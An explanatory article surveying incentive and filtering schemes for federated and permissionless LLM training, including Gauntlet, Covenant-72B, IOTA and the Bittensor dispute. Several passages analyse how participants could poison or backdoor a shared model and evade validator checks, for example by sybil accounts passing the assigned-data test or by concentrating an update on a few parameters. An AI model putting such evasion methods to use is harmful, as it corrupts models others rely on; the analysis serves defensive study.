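One filter uses 20 labelled examples per class, or 200 for a ten-class task. The server works out what update each class alone would produce, then checks whether a client's update looks like a mixture of these. A client with data from only two classes can pass this test even if its model fails on the other eight. On three image datasets, the filter rejected less than 2 per cent of the high-loss honest updates and at least 96 per cent of the malicious ones.

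The results were worse on news articles, where the filter rejected nearly 10 per cent of the high-loss honest updates and missed one type of attack completely. The theory assumes that clients differ only in how common each class is. If the same disease looks different on two hospitals' scanners, the theory's guarantees no longer apply. An attacker can also design a harmful update that looks like an honest mixture. One such attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4 to 65.6 per cent, and Sun and colleagues accept that their filter can't be used to prove such an update malicious.

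Average loss is an even weaker defence against targeted attacks. A backdoor triggered by a small mark in the picture needn't change the loss on ordinary pictures, and the server can't add the mark to its test set unless it knows what the mark is. An attack on a rare class is slightly easier to notice, but if the class makes up 1 per cent of the examples and the attack raises its loss by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.1, far too little to push a good model above 2.5. Commey and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

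### Rewards for reliable alarms

In *CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025), clients do the testing. Each client keeps part of its data as a private test set and raises an alarm if the shared model is clearly less accurate on it than the client's own previous model. The server then compares the accuracy of clients that raised alarms with that of clients that didn't, and uses the result to decide whose updates to discard and whether to revert to an earlier shared model. It also bans clients that it repeatedly judges malicious, though they have some chance of returning.

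Clients share a fixed reward in proportion to the product of three numbers: the reliability of their alarms, the number of examples they use in each training step, and how closely their data match the overall distribution. If two clients share a reward of 100 and differ only in alarm reliability, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, they receive 60 and 40.

The third number makes unusual data less profitable. It equals one minus the square of the ratio of the client's difference from the overall distribution to the largest difference the server accepts. A client at half the limit scores 0.75, while one at 90 per cent scores 0.19 and earns about a quarter as much for the same work.

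Xie and colleagues prove that their game has a unique equilibrium, in which clients choose how much data to use by comparing their reward with their training cost. The clients' utility includes no gain from attacking, so the equilibrium doesn't show that attacks are unprofitable. The simulated attackers are also fixed. They make up as much as 80 per cent of the clients, although the robustness analysis assumes they make up less than half.

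The earlier system Siren+ is the closest comparison for alarms without rewards. CoSIFL was more accurate than Siren+ when 80 per cent of clients were malicious and the data differed strongly between clients, and Xie and colleagues credit CoSIFL's incentives. But other design differences between the two systems could explain the result. The rewards can't have deterred attackers who ignored them, so if they helped, they must have done so by changing which clients the server selected or how much data the honest clients used.

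### Payments based on reputation

*MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) pays clients according to their contribution, speed and reputation. The reputation score is mainly designed to catch clients that lie about their computing resources or add too much privacy noise to their updates. The server estimates how long training should take with the resources a client reports, and treats a much longer time as suspicious. It looks for excessive noise by checking whether the client's contribution score is unusual. It multiplies the probabilities from the two checks, so 0.9 and 0.8 give a reliability of 0.72, and drops clients below a chosen threshold.

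In tests with 100 clients, ten of them liars, the server removed every liar and no honest client when the clients' data were similar. Choosing a threshold was harder on ADULT, a dataset for predicting people's incomes, when the clients' data differed. The lowest threshold removed no honest clients but left 1.4 liars on average, while the highest removed all ten liars and ten honest clients.

Madabushi and colleagues report that MURIM is up to 85 per cent more robust to attacks. For model poisoning, this figure comes from comparing MURIM's accuracy loss of 0.87 points with the 5.92 points lost by DP-FedAvg, a baseline that adds noise for privacy. Plain FedAvg lost 1.29 points, only 0.42 more than MURIM. Krum is listed as a baseline but is missing from these results.

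The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of reputation, payment and aggregation, because MURIM has its own rule for combining updates, which gives more weight to those that point in unusual directions. If nine clients send updates in the same direction and a tenth sends one at a right angle to them, the tenth can receive up to half the total weight. That would help a hospital with rare patients, but it could also help an attacker that the reputation score misses.

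Madabushi and colleagues compare what reliable and unreliable clients earn, which is closer to a test of incentives than accuracy alone. Reliable clients earned more under MURIM and under every baseline, though the gap was largest under MURIM. But the clients that lied could not change their behaviour in response. Madabushi and colleagues leave to future work a formal proof of incentive compatibility and protection against clients that coordinate their lies.

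## Rewards and exclusion in open training of large language models

Commey, Xie, Madabushi and their colleagues tested their payment rules on simulated attackers, which kept attacking no matter how much they earned. Participants in Templar, a project for training large language models over the internet, earned real money and could change their behavior in response. Anyone could join, with any hardware and without identification. Templar ran on Bittensor, a blockchain whose subnets each reward one kind of AI work with cryptocurrency tokens.

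*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Templar's incentive system, Gauntlet, which both pays clients and decides whose updates enter the model. Templar calls its clients peers, and Bittensor calls them miners. Validators, who are also network participants, score updates in place of a server. The training text is public, so a validator knows which data a client should have used.

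### Scoring an update by its effect on the loss

In each round, a client trains on some of the text and uploads its update during a short window at the end. A validator applies the update to a copy of the model and computes

loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where θ is the current model, Δ is the client's update, D is a random batch of text and β is a step size. If the update lowers the loss from 2.800 to 2.795, it scores 0.005. If it raises the loss to 2.900, it scores −0.100. Commey and colleagues' loss threshold would pay a client for returning the model unchanged, but here such a client scores zero.

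The validator uses a smaller step size, β, than training does, because one client's update is noisier than an average of many. Lidin and colleagues found that with larger steps, the scores often turned negative and ranked clients inconsistently.

Even with small steps, a client that never changes its strategy can get very different scores from one round to the next. The ranking within a round is more reliable, and clients that process more text tend to rank higher. The validator therefore treats each round as a match between five randomly chosen clients and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

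Testing only five clients a round leaves long gaps between tests when there are many clients. According to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, a subnet can have up to 192 miners (clients). In a full subnet, a validator would test each client about once every 38 rounds. A client with a good rating could start sending harmful updates and keep that rating for dozens of rounds. With 25 clients, the average gap would be five rounds.

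### Copied updates and duplicate accounts

Clients combine the updates themselves, so each client needs to download the others' files. A lazy client can copy a good update and upload it as its own before the window closes. One participant can also register several accounts and upload the same update from each. The loss score detects neither trick, because a copy of a good update lowers the loss as much as the original does.

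Gauntlet therefore assigns each client its own portion of the text in every round, which the client must include in its training. The validator computes the loss score on the assigned portion and on random text. An update should help most on text that the client trained on, so the validator records +1 if the assigned portion has the higher score and −1 if it has the lower one. It keeps a running average of these results:

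μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × (the latest +1 or −1).

The constant γ sets how slowly old results fade. If an honest client's assigned portion wins 80 per cent of the time, μ settles at about 0.6. A copier has trained on neither text, so its assigned portion wins only about half the time and μ stays near zero. A client's overall score is μ times its rating, so with a rating of 30 the honest client scores 18 and the copier scores about zero.

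This test doesn't require the validator to repeat any training, so clients can use more data or better methods than the standard script. Under proof-of-learning, a client that improved on the prescribed method would fail the check.

A participant with one powerful machine and ten accounts may be able to pass the test by training a single update on all ten assigned portions and uploading it ten times. Each copy should still improve the model more on its own account's portion than on random text. The margin would be smaller, because each portion makes up at most a tenth of the training data, but μ records only which score was higher.

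Lidin and colleagues don't report testing this attack or ordinary copying. Their simulations compared a standard client with one that processed twice as much text and one that had fallen three rounds behind, and the ratings distinguished all three.

### Fast checks and the 0.75 penalty

Since loss tests take a lot of computing, the validator also runs less demanding checks on a larger group of clients. A client fails these checks if it uploads outside the window, uploads nothing or uses the wrong format.

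A client can also fail if its copy of the model falls out of sync with the shared model. Each client sends two values from every tensor (block of parameters) in its copy. Gauntlet moves each parameter up or down by the same amount in every round, so the validator estimates how many rounds the client has missed by dividing the average difference between these values and its own by that amount. The limit is 3. The estimate is rough because moves in opposite directions cancel. A client would reach the limit after missing three rounds if parameters kept moving in the same direction, but after about 15 if they moved at random.

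Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to 24 per cent of its original value. The effect on pay is larger because rewards depend on the square of the score. If the lowest score in the network is zero, one failure reduces a client's weight in the payment formula by 44 per cent, and five reduce it by 94 per cent. An honest client with an unreliable internet connection receives the same penalty as a careless client.

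The penalty for uploading late also raises the scores of clients that are already failing the assigned-data test. If μ is −0.4, for example, multiplying it by 0.75 gives −0.3.

### Squared reward shares

The validator turns the scores into shares of the reward by subtracting the lowest score in the network and squaring the result:

share of client i = (score_i − lowest score)² / (the sum of the same squares for all clients).

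Lidin and colleagues chose the square to encourage participants to use all their hardware for one account. Suppose a participant can run either one strong account that scores 10 above the minimum or ten weak ones that each score 1 above it. The strong account has a weight of 100, while the ten weak ones have a combined weight of 10. In the table, all other clients are assumed to have a combined weight of 900.

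| Accounts | Combined weight | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| One scoring 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Ten scoring 1 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Ten copies scoring 10 each | 1,000 | 52.6% |

The rule discourages splitting hardware but makes undetected copying profitable. Ten copies of the strong account earn more than five times as much as the original, with hardly any extra work. The rule therefore depends on the assigned-data test to catch duplicates.

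Even without copying, squaring discourages participants from splitting their hardware across accounts only if a combined account would score much higher. One account earns more than ten smaller ones together when its score is more than √10 (about 3.2) times as far above the minimum as each of theirs. Ratings come from rankings, so ten times the hardware may not raise the score that much.

A participant could also profit by adding an account that performs badly on purpose. Suppose rewards are proportional to the square of each client's distance from the lowest score, and three clients score 20, 15 and 10. Their distances are 10, 5 and 0, so the middle client gets 20 per cent of the reward. If its owner adds an account that scores 0, the distances become 20, 15, 10 and 0, and the middle client's share rises to 31 per cent. This works only if nobody else already scores that low, and the extra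 income has to cover the cost of the account.

### Fifteen updates in the model

Gauntlet uses the same scores for exclusion. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the 15 clients with the highest scores each had a weight of 1/15 in the combined update, and all others had a weight of zero. A client ranked sixteenth could still earn tokens, even though its update was not used. Paying clients below the cutoff is useful because clients often drop out, and the next in line can take over at once. The validator includes the current top 15 in every round of fast checks, so a client that goes offline soon loses its place.

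Undetected duplicates therefore threaten the model as well as the budget. A participant with ten copies in the top 15 would control two thirds of the average, more than a robust aggregation rule could tolerate.

Clients can change their own software, but honest clients have a strong reason to apply the validator's list, because a client that averaged a different set of updates would drift from the shared model and fail the synchronisation check.

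### What the incentives miss

Lidin and colleagues warn that some malicious behaviour may not affect the scores, and that a client may send one very harmful update before its score falls. They also note that honest participants can send faulty updates while experimenting with ways to earn more.

The simplest way for a client to do sudden harm is to send a very large update. After averaging, Gauntlet keeps only the sign of each entry, so every parameter moves by one fixed step. This limits the size of the combined update, but one client can still set its direction by sending large enough values. If 14 clients send 1 and the fifteenth sends −1,000, the average is about −66 and the parameter moves down.

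Gauntlet therefore rescales all updates to the same length before averaging. In this example the −1,000 becomes −1, the average is 0.87 and the parameter moves up. Lidin and colleagues expect little harm to honest clients, who all train on random samples of the same text, so their updates should have similar lengths. They report that rescaling greatly reduced the influence of faulty and malicious clients, but give no figures. They also report that it didn't slow training in simulations where everyone cooperated.

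Rescaling limits a client's total influence, but the client can still concentrate that influence on a few parameters. Suppose updates have 10,000 entries and a Euclidean norm of 1. An evenly spread honest update has entries of 0.01, so 14 honest clients that agree contribute a total of 0.14 to each parameter. An attacker that concentrates its whole update on 50 parameters contributes 0.141 to each of them, just enough to decide their direction. Real updates are compressed and less even, so the numbers would differ. But a backdoor might need only a few parameters, and it needn't raise the loss on the validator's random text.

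Gauntlet's penalty for cheating is also smaller than in schemes that take deposits. Lidin and colleagues describe stakes put up by validators, not clients, so a client that cheats can lose future income but pays no fine. F is therefore zero in the earlier inequality, and cheating is deterred only when g ≤ qR. If a client expects to earn 100 over the rest of the run and cheating carries a 50 per cent chance of losing it, Gauntlet can deter cheating for an outside gain of up to 50. The client can also return under a new name, though a new account starts with μ at zero and has to build up its score.

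### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

The first large run lasted 20,000 rounds. Lidin and colleagues compared the resulting model with one of the same size that they trained conventionally with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and with published results for DeMo, the method Templar's clients used to compress their updates. The scores are percentages of correct answers on tests of everyday reasoning and school science.

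| Model | Training tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar, open participation | 100 to 200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| DeMo, published results | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

The open run matched the conventional one over the same number of rounds, but it may have used more text to do so. The validators couldn't measure how much text each client processed, and the total could have been two thirds more than the conventional model received.

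In the first half of the run, Templar's loss fell faster than the AdamW model's. Lidin and colleagues suggest that clients processed extra text or adjusted their settings to earn more. This is some evidence that the payments affected clients' effort, but it doesn't show whether they deterred manipulation. Some of the adjustments may not have helped the final model, since the loss score rewards only immediate improvement.

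### Covenant-72B

The same developers, by then working as Covenant AI, used Gauntlet to train a much larger model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens and calls this the largest collaborative training run of its kind. It was still small compared with the training runs of leading AI companies. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, citing the research organisation Epoch AI in January 2026, put decentralised runs at about a thousandth of the size of frontier runs.

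Anyone could join, but the developers expected each client to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which few individuals own. In each round, clients trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, which they had compressed by a factor of more than 146.

The developers adapted Gauntlet so that the validator ran its fast checks on every client and admitted up to 20 updates per round instead of 15. They also allowed clients' assigned portions of text to overlap, and scaled updates relative to their median length so that no unusually large update could dominate.

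On average, 24.4 clients submitted updates in each round, and updates from 16.9 of them were used in the model. The other 7.5, or 31 per cent, were left out, but this isn't a rate of attempted manipulation. Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet filtered out updates that failed checks, seemed to be of low quality or looked like copies, but they don't count each kind. The limit of 20 would also have excluded some good updates whenever more than 20 clients qualified.

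Participation was also lower than planned for part of the run, and the developers had to extend the training schedule to reach their target number of training tokens. Token rewards did not guarantee a full set of clients, although the developers credit them with quickly attracting replacements when clients left.

At least 70 accounts contributed. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the number of participants, because an account can change owners. But one participant can own several accounts, so there could have been fewer than 70 participants.

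The finished model was compared with LLM360 K2, which has 65 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, both trained in conventional data centres. The models answered without seeing worked examples first.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
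| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, after training on less text than either. However, LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and the three models were trained on different data. The choice of data clearly affected scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Covenant-72B scored 62.5, below the other two models, until a short final phase of training on better text raised its score to 67.1.

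Lidin and colleagues also compared Covenant-72B with INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, two decentralised models whose organisers approved every participant in advance. Covenant-72B outscored both on all seven tests, which shows that a run without vetting can produce a better model than earlier runs that relied on it. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of vetting, however, because the two vetted models had only 10 and 40 billion parameters.

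Neither Gauntlet run was compared with a run without rewards. The good results could mean that payments deterred manipulation, that the filters removed it, or that few participants wanted to manipulate the model. A useful comparison would keep the same filters but pay an equal amount to every client that passed the fast checks. Any increase in the number of clients sending copied or harmful updates would measure how much manipulation the performance-based payments had deterred.

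### Who pays, and what the checking costs

Gauntlet's payments don't sum to zero among the clients, and no customer buys the updates. Bittensor pays with new tokens. BTC-ECHO reports that the network halved its daily issue of TAO, its main token, from 7,200 to 3,600 in December 2025. At TAO's early April 2026 price of $338, the whole network's daily issue was worth about $1.2 million. Holders of existing tokens bear the cost, because each new token reduces their share of the total.

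Each subnet also issues its own token, and its income depends on investors. A subnet receives newly issued TAO only if it attracts more money than it loses. The designer of the training run therefore cannot set the R in the deterrence condition. A fall in the token's price weakens the incentive to be honest even if the clients and the checks stay the same.

Validators must stake tokens, which they can lose for dishonest or faulty scoring. A procedure called Yuma Consensus combines the validators' scores. Lidin and colleagues don't say how large the stake is, so it is unclear whether the stake exceeds what a dishonest validator could gain.

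Validators face the verifier's dilemma too, since copying another validator's scores takes less work than testing updates. According to CVJ.CH, Bittensor has encrypted the scores since July 2024 and revealed them only later, to prevent such copying.

Templar relied on a single validator, the one with the largest stake, to choose the updates that entered the model. This validator published the list of the top 15 clients and the saved copies of the model that new clients downloaded. Stakes and consensus therefore protected the payments better than they protected the model. Lidin and colleagues call the reliance on one validator a simplification that later versions could remove.

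The loss tests probably take little computing, though Lidin and colleagues don't report how much. For each of five clients, the validator measures the loss on two pieces of text before and after applying the update. If each measurement used 20,000 tokens, the validator would process 400,000 tokens a round, about as many as one client processes when running the standard script. Measuring a loss takes roughly a third of the computing needed to train on the same text, so the tests would add about 2 per cent to the computing done by 15 clients. If ten validators each ran the tests, they would add about 22 per cent.

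### Winner-takes-all rewards and hoarded models

Gauntlet already favours the best clients by squaring how far each score is above the minimum, and a larger exponent would favour them more. With an exponent of 10, a client scoring 10 above the minimum would have 1,024 times the weight of one scoring 5 above it, and in the extreme case the best client would receive all the weight.

In 2024, miners on Bittensor's subnet 9 trained separate models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the rewards went to the winner. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) write in *INCENTIVISED ORCHESTRATED TRAINING ARCHITECTURE (IOTA)* that this encouraged miners to hoard their models, but they give no figures on how common hoarding was. They are from Macrocosmos, the company behind the subnet's new design.

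A miner can have an incentive to withhold its best model. Suppose the best published model has a loss of 2.50 and a miner has privately reached 2.40. If it publishes that model, rivals can study it and build on it. It can instead publish a version with a loss of 2.49, collect the whole reward and keep the better one until somebody overtakes it. This breaks no rules, but the other participants lose the benefit of the miner's progress.

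IOTA replaces the contest with a single model whose layers are spread across many clients. It pays each client a fixed amount for every unit of training that validators confirm. A validator secretly follows a randomly chosen client, repeats its calculations and compares the results. Clients don't know when a validator is watching, so a client that skips half its work loses half its expected pay.

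Clients then gain nothing from hoarding or from invention. Quinque and colleagues accept that clients can't improve the training method, because validators must be able to reproduce each client's work. Gauntlet lets clients experiment but relies on a noisy score to evaluate the results.

Repeating the work also takes more computing than Gauntlet's loss tests, because a validator needs about as much computing as the client it is checking. Five validators for 100 clients, each checking one client at a time, would add 5 per cent to the total computing and leave 95 clients unchecked at any moment.

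IOTA also checks the stage when clients average their copies of a layer. It divides the parameters into sections and assigns one to each possible pair of clients. Both clients average the same section, so a false result from one conflicts with the other's. With 50 clients there are 1,225 sections. Quinque and colleagues argue that clients can't collude because they know only their own sections, but accounts with the same owner can share this information. Someone who owned ten of the 50 accounts would control both results for 45 sections, or 3.7 per cent of the parameters.

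A further proposal, CLASP, would trace each batch's route through the layers and flag clients whose routes tend to have a high loss. It worked in a toy simulation with 25 clients, where each malicious client on a route raised the average loss by 10 per cent. This increase is more than twice the normal variation between batches, so a subtler attack would be harder to detect. The first release of IOTA, which Quinque and colleagues scheduled for June 2025, did not include CLASP. Macrocosmos still runs the system, and its page *Subnet 9 IOTA* offers an application for contributing from home.

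### The dispute over Templar and a new contest

TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that after the Covenant-72B run finished in late March 2026, Templar's subnet destroyed nearly all the tokens that would otherwise have gone to miners. TAO Daily is a trade site close to the network.

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network and suspending payments to Covenant's subnets. Both men co-authored the Gauntlet paper. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

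Steeves denied that he could suspend payments. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he says that he sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that his sales affected the subnets' income as any other holder's would. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's allegations. Dare also faced criticism, and TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that he sold all his holdings as he left.

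Whoever is right, the dispute shows how much clients' pay depended on people outside the training run. According to Steeves, a holder can change a subnet's income by selling its tokens. The token of Templar's subnet lost 57.5 per cent of its value after the announcement, according to MyToken's *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor and the Ecosystem Takes a Hit*, a less established source. If a run had been paying clients in that token at the time, the largest outside gain that Gauntlet's rewards could outweigh would have fallen by the same percentage.

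Steeves relaunched the subnet within days as Teutonic, replacing Gauntlet with a contest. TAO Daily reports that validators test each challenger's model on 10,000 samples, and the model with the lowest loss becomes "king". Its owner receives all of the subnet's payments until another model wins. Teutonic thus returned to winner-takes-all rewards, which Macrocosmos had abandoned on subnet 9. In TAO Daily's view, the advantage is that miners can compete through better data or methods, since only the loss counts.

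With a single prize, a miner gains nothing by running ten identical accounts, because only one can win. Copying the leading model earns nothing either, because a challenger has to outperform it. But miners who train a losing model also earn nothing, so they again have an incentive to hoard.

dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the description of a model from the contest, gives the results of 70 days between June and August 2026. Miners trained challengers from the current best model, and 203 of 2,163 duels produced a new king. The average reign lasted about eight hours. Such quick turnover makes hoarding risky, because a rival may overtake the hidden model before its owner uses it.

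With so many duels, some challengers may also win by luck. The contest requires a statistically robust improvement, but if a challenger no better than the king had a 1 per cent chance of passing, 2,000 such duels would still produce about 20 false winners. A participant with many accounts could improve its odds by entering more often. The best model was the 191st king, so at least some later winners took the prize without improving on that model.
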